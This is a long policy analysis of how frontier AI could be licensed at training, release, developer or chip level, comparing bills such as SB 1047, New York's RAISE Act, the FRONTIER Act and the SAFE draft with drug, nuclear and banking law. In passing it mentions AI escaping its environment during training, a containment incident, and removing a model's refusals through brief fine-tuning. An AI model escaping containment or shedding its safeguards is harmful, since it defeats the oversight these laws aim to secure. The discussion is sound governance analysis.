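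California had earlier considered requiring developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could vouch for its safety. The requirement appeared in an early draft of SB 1047, according to LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Even this was not a license, because developers would have judged their own models. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, the legislature tried again with SB 53 but left out the pre-training requirements, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

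The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A crime of training without a permit would have to specify which computation counts and when the law first applies to a developer. The Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. It also covers a person who has initiated training and "intends to use" enough computation to cross the threshold, so it applies when the run starts rather than when the total passes 10^26. Prosecutors could prove that intention from budgets and chip reservations.

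One section of the New York law is structured like a permit requirement. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement only has to identify the company, its owners and its contacts, and the section gives officials no power to reject one because a model looks dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue that makes a developer "large". For failures such as not publishing a required document or not reporting an incident, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. All of these penalties are civil. A legislature that wanted a permit crime could keep nearly all of the section, replacing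 the disclosure statement with a license and the daily fine with a prison term.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In Congress, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act used the same 10^26 threshold and also covered anyone who had started training, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

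The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* might not have made unlicensed training a crime, although at first it appears to. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the bill in December 2024 as S. 5616. It defined a developer to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of a covered model, which might describe a company that had reserved a cluster and loaded its data. But a covered model had to use more than 10^26 operations, be either general-purpose or designed for a field such as biology or cyber operations, and be "accessible to users in the United States". Because a model has no users at the start of training, a company could have argued that there was no covered model yet, and so no developer with any duties.

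The penalty section confirms that the senators were concerned with release. The bill required developers to test a covered model and notify a new office in the Commerce Department before deploying it. The office could review the model, normally within 90 days, and prohibit its deployment if the developer had not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model carried up to ten years in prison. Any other breach carried a civil fine of up to $1 million a day.

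A company that trained an enormous model in secret would thus have committed no crime under S. 5616. Releasing one without notifying anybody would not have been a crime either, because the office could prohibit a model only after a review, which began with the developer's notice. Only developers who had given notice therefore risked prison. The bill expired about two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

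### Proposals for a true training license

Two advocacy organizations have proposed the step these legislatures avoided. The first proposal, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would create three licenses. A developer would need a training license for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and would have to submit detailed plans for reducing the model's risks, including procedures for shutting it down. The operator of a data center capable of more than 10^17 operations a second, roughly a hundred H100 chips at their rated speed, would need a compute license. A developer building on a licensed model would need an application license, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the changes significantly increased the model's capabilities.

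ControlAI mentions criminal punishment for breaking a separate list of proposed prohibitions, but not for training without a license. The list includes AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that can escape its designated environment, and AI that improves other AI systems. If a developer broke these prohibitions, the regulator could take away its licenses, delete its systems and "even criminally pursue" it. The prohibitions would also apply below the compute threshold.

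This gives up much of what makes the training run attractive as a licensable act. To convict, a prosecutor would have to prove what a model could do, perhaps against expert witnesses who disagreed. It would be easier to prove that the developer had run a certain amount of computation without a license. ControlAI could fix this by adding a sentence that makes unlicensed training itself an offense.

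The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) introduced a complete model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, with both criminal and civil liability. The blogger thezvi went through it section by section in *RTFB*. The bill sorts AI systems into four tiers. A system whose final training run used less than 10^24 operations starts in the lowest tier, which has no restrictions. At 10^24 operations or more, the developer must register its plan before training, including the run's maximum computation and location, and then test the system monthly. If the system scores 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks, the developer must stop training and report the result.

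The system then counts as "high-concern", and the developer needs separate permits for the hardware, the training, the weights and the deployment. Panels of three officials would decide applications within 60 days, which is not long for a project that takes months to plan. The monthly test is sensible because abilities are hard to forecast, and the developer only has to measure them and stop in time. But the test makes it less clear when a developer needs permits. A system can also be high-concern because its capabilities are "at or very near the frontier", which a developer can't determine by multiplying parameters by tokens.

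The bill's fast track is meant to keep ordinary AI out of this process. The developer of a self-driving car, a weather forecaster, a fraud detector or an image generator could apply with a form of less than two pages. Thezvi liked having an easy waiver but doubted that it should depend on a system's intended use rather than its capabilities. Jules Robins, another reader of the bill, gave the example of a model built only to predict supply and demand, which might do so best by learning to forecast events all over the world. The exemption is therefore more convincing for a small specialized system than for a very large one with a narrow stated purpose.

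The Center's 2024 bill would make permit violations crimes. According to thezvi, it would be a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, to train after the government has refused a permit, to knowingly violate a permit's conditions, or to knowingly lie in an application. But using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be only a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year in prison and a fine. Thezvi disliked the resulting incentive. A developer that expects a refusal would risk at least ten years in prison by applying and then training anyway, but at most one year by never applying.

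Some difference in penalty is justified, because a person who has been refused a license certainly knows that the run is illegal, but the gap is still far too wide. S. 5616 had a similar fault, and the older permit crimes show how to avoid it. A person who willfully holds plutonium without a license faces the same maximum sentence whether or not they ever applied for one. A training statute could likewise set one maximum sentence for anyone who knowingly exceeded the threshold without a license, and a lighter penalty for those who had merely miscounted.

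A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) announced a narrower bill. Developers would get permits for deployment after an independent audit, and those that spend less than $1 billion on training would be exempt. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion would pay for almost 9×10^26 operations, well above the state laws' threshold, and for more as chips improve. The announcement lists liability for damages among the key provisions but, unlike the 2024 announcement, does not mention criminal penalties. Even the group that drafted the fullest version of a training permit had shifted its attention to release, at least in how it presented its case.

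### Punishing research before anyone knows what it will produce

There is no trained model to test when a run starts. A company that trained without a license would commit a crime by doing calculations on its own machines, even if the finished model was harmless or was never released. Drug law does not go this far, since a chemist may make a new compound without asking the FDA. A critic can consistently accept licensing for the release of models but reject it for training.

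The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports a broader form of this view among people who would regulate the uses of AI and leave developers free to experiment. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center's 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" in a comment that thezvi quotes. A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it occurs, and courts are especially suspicious of such bans. Refusing a training license, unlike refusing a release license, also prevents anyone from learning what the model could have done, so nobody can show that the refusal was a mistake.

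Proponents answer that the ignorance is part of the danger, because a thief may copy a model's weights before anyone discovers that it has a dangerous ability. That risk makes nuclear reactors a closer comparison than drugs, since a reactor's builder needs a license to build it as well as to operate it.

Supporters of licensing can also say that nearly all research falls below the threshold. A university group's run of 10^23 operations is one-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold, and each run would count separately. New York goes further and exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic research. That exemption does little harm in a disclosure law, but it would be a mistake in a licensing law, because a run of 10^26 operations is no safer on a campus than elsewhere.

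An official can set sensible conditions without knowing what a model will be able to do. Under the Center's 2024 bill, the assessment of a training application would have depended partly on its limits on computation, its prediction of how the system's capabilities would develop, its plan for halting if the results departed from that prediction, and its safeguards against the system escaping during training. An expert can judge all of these before the run begins. A developer who skipped them would have done wrong even if the model proved harmless, just as a driver who runs a red light does wrong even if the road is empty.

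The answer is less persuasive as a defense of refusing a license altogether. With no model to examine, the official can judge only the applicant. The same bill would have weighed the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation, and thezvi, who supports much of the bill, feared that this would let the government favor insiders or reject someone it disliked. Scaling laws help only a little, since they forecast a model's error rate better than its particular abilities. The fairest training license would therefore be one that the government had to grant to any developer who met published requirements for security, testing and stopping. A legislature that believes no precautions would be enough above some size of run, as ControlAI believes about superintelligence, should forbid those runs openly rather than leave an official to reject each application.

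## The case for licensing release and deployment

A release license avoids the main objection to a training license, which is that licensing training punishes research. Developers would be free to build any model they liked and would need approval only before deploying it, much as drug law treats chemists. The main bills now before Congress place their controls at or near deployment, although "release" is harder to define for a model than for a drug.

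### Why release resembles the sale of a drug

A company can't sell a model in secret. It has to open a website or a programming interface, publish prices and tell customers what the model can do. To prove an unlicensed release, a prosecutor could start with the company's announcement, then use invoices and access logs to show who had the model and when. A senior executive usually approves a launch, so the prosecutor would also have an individual to charge.

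The date of an offense can greatly affect the penalty, because many permit statutes set fines by the day. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a jury had convicted a gas company of storing mercury without a permit, which carried a fine of up to $50,000 a day. The trial judge accepted a maximum of $38.1 million, based on 762 days, although the jury had not been asked to decide how long the violation lasted. The Supreme Court held that the jury must find any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. That finding may be hard for jurors to make about mercury stored in a disused building, but it would be easier for a public launch, because the date is undisputed.

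Licensing release also has an advantage over licensing training, because the model already exists and can be tested. An official can ask chemists to test whether it will help them make a nerve agent. If the official then refuses a license, the developer can rerun the tests and challenge the results in court, which it can't do when the refusal comes before training.

Tests will still miss some dangers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who called pre-deployment testing important but "not enough" and urged legislators to add a system for reporting harm. Drug manufacturers already must report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within fifteen days, and the agency can withdraw a drug's approval. An AI license could carry a similar reporting duty, with a penalty for breach.

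Licensing only release leaves companies free to do research, but it also means they may hold a finished model for months without a license, during which it could be stolen or used by their own staff. Supporters of release licensing have to accept this risk or extend the license to internal deployment. Internal deployment is harder to observe than release, so extending the license would give up some of the visibility that made release an attractive point to regulate.

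### What the bills would require

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing framework, which is posted on Blumenthal's Senate website. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models would have had to register with an independent body, which would have licensed them on conditions that included pre-deployment testing. The bill the senators introduced in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is milder. It would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without joining a Department of Energy testing program and giving the department whatever it requests, including the training data and weights. Biometric Update puts the threshold for an advanced system at 10^26 training operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it.

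The department's testers would try to get around each model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers are likely to, then give the developer a report. Because no provision lets the department refuse permission, a developer that took part fully could still deploy its model after a terrible report. The bill therefore creates a duty to submit to testing, not a license.

The bill defines deploying as an action by a covered developer to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" an advanced system "outside the custody of the developer". The definition expressly includes open-source release. A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in commerce, including anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". The duty to take part in the program therefore begins before deployment, and a company that started a large run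 and ignored the department would owe the fine even if it never released anything.

That fine is "not less than $1,000,000 per day". The bill names no mental state and sets no prison term. It also does not label the fine civil or criminal, and courts look first at Congress's label when deciding whether a penalty is criminal (*United States v. Ward*, 1980). A court would probably treat the fine as civil, since a crime with no mental state and such a large minimum would be very unusual, but the drafters should have settled the point. Biometric Update considers the amount high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That is doubtful at the minimum rate, which comes to $365 million a year, or less than one percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, although the bill sets no maximum.

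Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would let the government block the release of advanced AI models. Schiff introduced it on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it "a full-on licensing regime", in which developers must get approval before release and independent organizations do the verification. The bill would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does under its unpublished framework. Schiff's earlier *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called for a law to put independent monitors inside AI companies.

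The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the evaluators would test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months.

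Neither bill seems to create a permit crime. In her office's statement on the SAFE outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs promised "civil penalties for violations" and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, but did not mention prison. Hashim and colleagues describe no criminal penalty in MONITOR either. The 2024 Senate bill S. 5616 included a ten-year sentence, but only for knowingly deploying a model that the government had already prohibited. An approval requirement like MONITOR's would supply most of what a permit crime needs. Congress would still have to make it a crime to knowingly release a covered model without approval, and define release carefully enough for a criminal court.

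A law licensing release would also have to specify what happens when the agency is slow. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law proposed a mandatory evaluation before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of that blueprint, notes that the evaluator could not block a model and that the developer could ship it once a deadline had passed. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as the agency's staffing. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed its tests.

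Congress has tried both default approval and explicit approval for drugs. Under the 1938 drug statute, an application took effect after sixty days unless the FDA acted. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the sixty days. The drug caused thousands of birth defects abroad, and in 1962 Congress barred the sale of any new drug until the FDA had approved it. Requiring explicit approval also makes prosecution simpler, because the court only has to decide whether the developer held a license, not whether a deadline had passed or an application was complete.

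### Which acts count as deployment

Developers often release a model in stages, so the wording of a law determines which stages count as deployment. The July 2026 version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that has since been revised, can be compared with the Risk Evaluation Act, though it required disclosure and outside assessment instead of a license. It defined deploying as making a frontier model available "to a third party for use, modification, copying ...". California's statute, in the copy on Counsel Stack, also refers to making a model available to a third party. The FRONTIER Act and the Risk Evaluation Act would treat the common cases as follows.

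| Case | Deployment under the Risk Evaluation Act? | Deployment under the July FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited preview for paying customers | Probably | Yes |
| Testing by an outside safety laboratory | Probably | No |
| Access for a partner that resells the model | Probably | Yes |
| First stage of a public rollout | Probably | Yes |
| Silent update to a live model | No new duty | New report if the change is "substantial" |
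| Developer's own agents on its own systems | No | No |
| Theft of the weights | No | No |
| Publication of the weights | Yes | Yes |

Each "probably" is there because the word "custody" is ambiguous. When customers use a model through a website, the developer keeps the weights, so it could argue that it has given nobody access to a system outside its custody. A court would be reluctant to agree, because that reading would exempt nearly every commercial model. But judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. A drafter could avoid this risk by referring to access by "any person other than the developer".

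Limited previews are harder. Suppose a developer gives forty companies a new model for six weeks and asks them to report faults. The FRONTIER definition excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. If the companies pay and use the model in their ordinary business, evaluation is hardly the main purpose, but a developer would be tempted to call every preview a test. Drug companies face the same temptation with clinical trials. The FDA forbids them to promote a trial drug as safe or effective, and they usually need its permission to charge patients for it. An AI statute could similarly exempt only unpaid access by a limited number of named testers. The Risk Evaluation Act has no such exemption, so hiring an outside laboratory to look for dangers could count as deploying the model.

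A cloud company that resells a model is plainly a third party, but a sister company may not be. The July FRONTIER text defines "affiliate" to add up the revenues of related companies, but does not specify whether an affiliate counts as a third party. A developer inside a large conglomerate could perhaps supply its model to tens of thousands of people in other divisions without deploying it. Another gap is companies that keep a model private and sell only its output, such as software or investment advice. Their customers never get access to the model, but its mistakes may still affect them.

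Staged rollouts cause less difficulty. The developer needs its license before any outsider gets access, even if the first stage reaches only one percent of its customers. The agency can regulate later stages through license conditions, such as a cap on the number of users until the developer has reported on the first month.

Developers also change models after release, sometimes without telling anyone. The Risk Evaluation Act lets a developer deploy as long as it participates in the program, so it can update its model freely. That gives the developer certainty, but the model it sells in December may not be the one the department tested in March. The July FRONTIER text required a new transparency report for a substantial modification, which it defined as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that calls for a new risk assessment. Its examples were new features, new ways for customers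 to fine-tune the model, and release of the weights. Retraining can make a model much better at hacking without changing how users access it, and a developer could argue that this does not change how the model is deployed. Officials would have had 180 days to write criteria.

A licensing statute could identify the licensed model exactly by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights that changes if even one weight is altered. Requiring a new license for every alteration would be absurd, so the statute could borrow drug law's workable compromise for manufacturing changes. A drug company needs FDA approval before making a major change, notifies the FDA of a moderate one, and lists minor ones in an annual report. The licensing agency could sort changes to a model by the amount of retraining and by the results of a fixed set of tests. A hash would not reveal changes to the surrounding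 software, such as a new tool that lets the model browse the internet, so the license would have to cover those separately.

Neither definition in the table covers a developer's own agents, meaning copies of a model that carry out long tasks on the company's systems. These agents can harm outsiders even though no outsider has access to them. The July FRONTIER text required large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. It also required them to report catastrophic risks from internal use, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after a July incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. California legislators,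 by contrast, had removed risk assessments of internally used models from SB 53's public reports. Developers instead give the state confidential summaries, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

SAFE is the only one of these bills that would require government testing before internal deployment. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI center, CAISI, require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A statute could define internal deployment as any use of a model within the company for a purpose other than training or testing it. An engineer who asked a new model to repair the payroll software would clearly have deployed it. If the model repaired the same software during reinforcement learning and the company kept the repairs, it would be less clear whether that was deployment. A sensible rule would count the use as deployment once the company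 relied on the output. But outsiders would rarely know when that had happened, so enforcing a license for internal deployment would require inspectors or informants.

A developer whose weights are stolen has not taken any action to release them, so it has not deployed them under the Risk Evaluation Act. The thief may not have deployed them either, even after posting the weights online, because the bill's ban covers only a "covered advanced artificial intelligence system developer", and a thief who has not substantially modified the model does not design, code, produce or own it. Under the July FRONTIER text, theft was a critical safety incident that the developer had to report. California counts theft as one only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Thieves already face up to ten years in prison for stealing trade secrets, or fifteen if they do it for a foreign government. A permit crime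 could add a penalty for the careless developer, but only if the developer already had a license with security conditions, which a developer that has not yet applied to release its model does not have.

### Publishing the weights

Open-weight release is easier to define than anything else in the table. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a statute proposed by the policy writer Dean Ball (2025), lists it separately from open-source release, hosted access and distribution on users' devices. The distinction is useful because an agency could reasonably approve a model for hosted access but refuse to let the developer publish its weights.

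Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so it deserves a stricter review, and examiners have to consider what the model could do after strangers alter it. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may discuss them readily after a few hours of further training on suitable examples, so examiners should try that training themselves before they approve publication.

Once the weights are public, many people may modify them. The Risk Evaluation Act would treat anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer, but does not define how much modification is substantial. A student who downloads a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, adapts it to answer questions about Icelandic law and posts the result has arguably deployed an advanced system, and would owe at least $1 million a day for not taking part in the department's program. Ball's draft also treated whoever fine-tunes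 a model as its developer. That is reasonable for a disclosure law aimed at large companies, but if acting without a permit were a crime, it could make thousands of hobbyists offenders. A compute threshold for modifications, such as the 3×10^25 operations in SB 1047, would exempt nearly all of them. But it would also exempt a person who used little compute to remove the model's safeguards, so the original release is the only practical point of control.

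Foreign developers limit how much that control can achieve. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights, describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for such models. An American license requirement would constrain American publishers most, since a company in Beijing could post its weights on a server outside the United States. Congress could require hosting sites to remove unlicensed models, but users could still download them elsewhere.

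Licensing release is also politically difficult. In July 2026 Nvidia organized an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Masnick reported on the technology site Techdirt that OpenAI and Google signed it after a few days and Anthropic did not. Masnick complained that Anthropic denied wanting a ban on open weights but supported banning whatever makes them useful.

Critics can make a similar objection to the SAFE draft, arguing that it would end open-weight frontier models in the United States without forbidding them. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company that publishes its model's weights can't watch for misuse or correct faults, as it could if it hosted the model, and it might face claims over copies it has never seen. Few companies would publish a model on those terms. Government standards could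 have the same effect if they required safeguards that any downloader can remove.

The sponsors' November statement does not discuss open weights. Its closest answer is Maloy's remark that companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems "go into wide use". That principle justifies testing a model before publication. If the tests showed that strangers could easily turn the model into a weapon, the law would serve its purpose by stopping the company from publishing it. But the principle does not justify holding the company responsible for everything strangers later do with a model that passed. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text, and they could meet that part of the objection by making people who substantially alter a model responsible for the alterations.

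### Whether publication is protected speech

The constitutional objection to licensing publication comes from a dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it along with its source code, the instructions a programmer writes. In 1992 the State Department told him he needed a license because the program was a munition. By the time his case reached the Ninth Circuit, the Commerce Department was in charge of the rules, which treated posting encryption code on the internet as an export but let anyone publish the same code in a printed book.

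In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority reasoned that cryptographers read and write source code to explain their ideas to one another, so officials who licensed its publication were licensing scientific expression. The rules let officials refuse a license whenever they thought publication would be contrary to national security or foreign policy, set no firm time limit for the whole process, and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a means of controlling a computer, and so had little to do with speech.

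The decision is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it later in 1999 to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place, so the decision binds no court. The majority had also carefully limited it. They did not hold that all software is expressive or decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, the version of a program that machines run and people can hardly read.

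Weights resemble object code more than source code. No programmer writes them, and nobody can learn a method by reading hundreds of billions of numbers. A paper that explains how a developer trained a model is speech in the ordinary sense, and the training program may be too, but a license for the weights would restrict neither. But researchers also publish weights so that others can check their results and study how models work, which is a large part of what Bernstein wanted to do with his code. A court could accept that publishing weights has some protection as speech and still uphold a license.

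Later decisions tend to support that view. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that courts must also consider what the code can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the law targeted the program's function rather than any message. That reasoning fits a model that can break into computers on its own. It fits less well when the danger is that a model will explain how to culture a virus, because refusing a license would then depend on the information the model conveys.

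Procedure may matter more than whether weights are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed officials to require approval before a showing only if they decided quickly, went to court themselves to defend a refusal, and could get a prompt ruling. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court required only clear standards and a route to court for a permit rule covering large events in parks, because officials did not consider what anyone would say there. An AI agency that applied published tests and gave reasons could meet the *Thomas* standard. To meet the *Freedman* standard, it would have to sue within a short fixed period or let the developer publish, much like the automatic approval that Congress abandoned for drugs. Congress could limit this problem by requiring positive approval for hosted access, where the company is selling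 a service, and using the *Freedman* procedure only when a developer wants to publish its weights.

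## The case for licensing developers or chips

Licensing either training or release requires a way to tell one model from another. Some writers would avoid that problem by licensing something that changes more slowly. A legislature could require a company to hold a license to operate as a frontier developer and punish it for breaching the license's duties, much as the law treats banks. Or it could license holders of large numbers of advanced chips. Chips are the part of AI development most like plutonium because they are physical, scarce and easy to count.

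### Licensing a business instead of its products

Bank supervisors license banks rather than individual loans. Under a 1933 federal statute, anyone who willfully runs a deposit-taking business without government authorization and supervision can go to prison for up to five years. A later statute on money transmitters, which send money for their customers, is a closer model. Anyone who knowingly "conducts, controls, manages, supervises, directs, or owns" such a business faces up to five years if it lacks a required state license or has not registered with the Treasury. In the state-license cases, the prosecutor need not prove that the defendant knew about the requirement. The verbs also address attribution, because they describe managers and owners rather than the company.

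Even these laws depend on an act. A business needs a charter because it takes deposits, and a utility needs a license because it runs a reactor. A legislature that licensed AI developers would still have to define the conduct that requires a license. The advantage is that officials would apply the definition once to each company instead of once to each model, and license conditions would govern what the company did afterward.

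Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses, but take no position on whether those developers should need a license. The possible duties they describe range from disclosure to the site licenses and constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

Their case begins with the faults of compute thresholds. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to computing for longer before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Lawyers could also argue about which operations count when a developer uses one model to write training data for another, restarts a failed run from a saved copy, or lets a model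 keep learning after release. The hardest case is when a large model invents a better design and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. If the threshold were based on dangerous abilities instead, a company could avoid being covered by the law by not looking for them.

Some risks come from a developer as a whole rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal its training methods, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also have two models that are dangerous when used together, such as a skilled agent that knows little biology and a weaker model trained on unpublished data about biological threats. A company's license could include conditions on vetting staff and guarding secrets, which would be awkward to include in a license for one training run or one release.

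Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance rather than drugs. Once a pill has left the factory, its maker usually can't make it more dangerous, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a sound product risky overnight. The comparison works well for hosted models, which the developer can change at any time, but badly for published weights, which leave the developer's control as completely as a pill does.

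Their approach would also deal with updates, without anyone having to decide whether an updated model was legally the same as the old one. A covered developer would report at regular intervals on major new abilities in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and would report big decisions in between.

Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They also suggest counting only spending on compute, or combining spending with a compute threshold. They expect a spending trigger to need fewer revisions than a model-based one, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than models, and legislators can follow a budget more easily than a training method. In 2025 they counted five to ten American firms at the frontier.

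A dollar threshold partly adjusts itself. If the price of computation halved every two years, $1 billion would buy four times as much of it after four years, and the law would keep targeting the largest developers. But, as with a compute threshold, better methods would let a company reach today's abilities while staying far below the trigger. A spending trigger would therefore remain a good way to identify the leading companies but become less reliable for identifying dangerous models.

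Ball and Ramakrishnan largely concede the second point. They write that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the leaders will still be necessary but may not be enough, and that they have no very good answer for the rest. They say strict rules on possessing and using powerful models might be needed, at serious risk to personal liberty.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and registry

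The FRONTIER Act combines a compute threshold with a spending test. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23. Its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

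The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 7×10^25 operations, uses 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning, and a year later uses another 2×10^25 to improve its coding. The total is 1.1×10^26, so the last step makes the company a frontier developer, even though that step alone is only a fifth of the threshold.

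The definition is less clear about a company that starts from someone else's model. If a startup adds 10^22 operations of training to a published model that took 2×10^26, the finished model is over the threshold, but the startup did only 1/20,000 of the training. It is doubtful that the startup "has trained" a frontier model, and a criminal statute should not leave that question to a jury.

Once a company is a frontier developer, its duties depend on its money.

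| Developer | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months, including affiliates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor each year, and register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verification organization for continuing assessment |

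The bill would license only the verification organizations, not the developers they inspect. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise any of the thresholds but could not lower them, even if small models became dangerous. A change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations, so developers would know which version governed them.

The registry is the bill's closest equivalent to a permit requirement. Starting ninety days after a company becomes large, it may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model, in whole or in part" without a current disclosure statement on file, though no company would have to file in the first year after enactment. The statement resembles New York's, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed. The civil penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, a little over one percent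 of the yearly AI spending of a company that only just qualifies. Another clause allows up to $1 million a day for violating any part of the same section. A court would probably apply the more specific figure, but the drafters should have said which they meant. The bill's only crime is willfully violating an emergency order, or causing someone else to violate one.

Suppose Congress replaced the daily fine with a prison term for knowingly operating unregistered. The prosecutor would have to prove that the company had started training a model above 10^26 operations, that its revenue and spending put it in the large tier, that the ninety days had passed, and that it went on developing, deploying or operating a frontier model with no current statement on file. The registry's records would settle the last point, and the company's accounts would provide much of the proof of its size. For example,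 a company with enough revenue whose three-year spending passed $1 billion in May would become large on June 1, and would be operating unregistered from August 30 if it had not filed. Nothing visible happens on that day, so the prosecutor should have to prove that the company knew it was in the large tier as well as what work it was doing.

"Operate" is a more useful verb than "deploy". The bill does not define "operate", but the word would naturally cover a company's own agents running on its own machines, which the definition of deployment leaves out. The prosecutor would also not have to show when testing ended and use began.

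Registration is still not a license, because no official can refuse to register a company. Congress could make it one by letting the Under Secretary refuse or revoke registration, and by making the duties in the table conditions of keeping it. Some of those duties would be poorly suited to criminal penalties. A large developer has to follow its own published safety framework, and if a breach could mean prison, its lawyers would have it promise as little as the minimum rules allowed. Criminal penalties would suit specific duties better, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours. Officials would also need penalties smaller than revocation, because they would hesitate to revoke the license of a company whose models much of the economy used.

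Rep. Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on November 19, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version, like the July version, relies on independent verification organizations, and that it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Trahan's office had said the July version's preemption clause was aimed at state laws such as New York's. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place, so a developer might have to file with both the federal government and New York State.

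### Licensing the chips

American law already makes it a crime to willfully export advanced AI chips without a required license, punishable by up to twenty years in prison. The Commerce Department's 2023 export rules identify these chips mainly by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value. The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's H100, which can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores 15,824.

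A domestic license could borrow that definition. It would have some of the nuclear statute's advantages, because nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a model's weights. It wouldn't require anyone to predict what a model might do or decide whether weights are speech.

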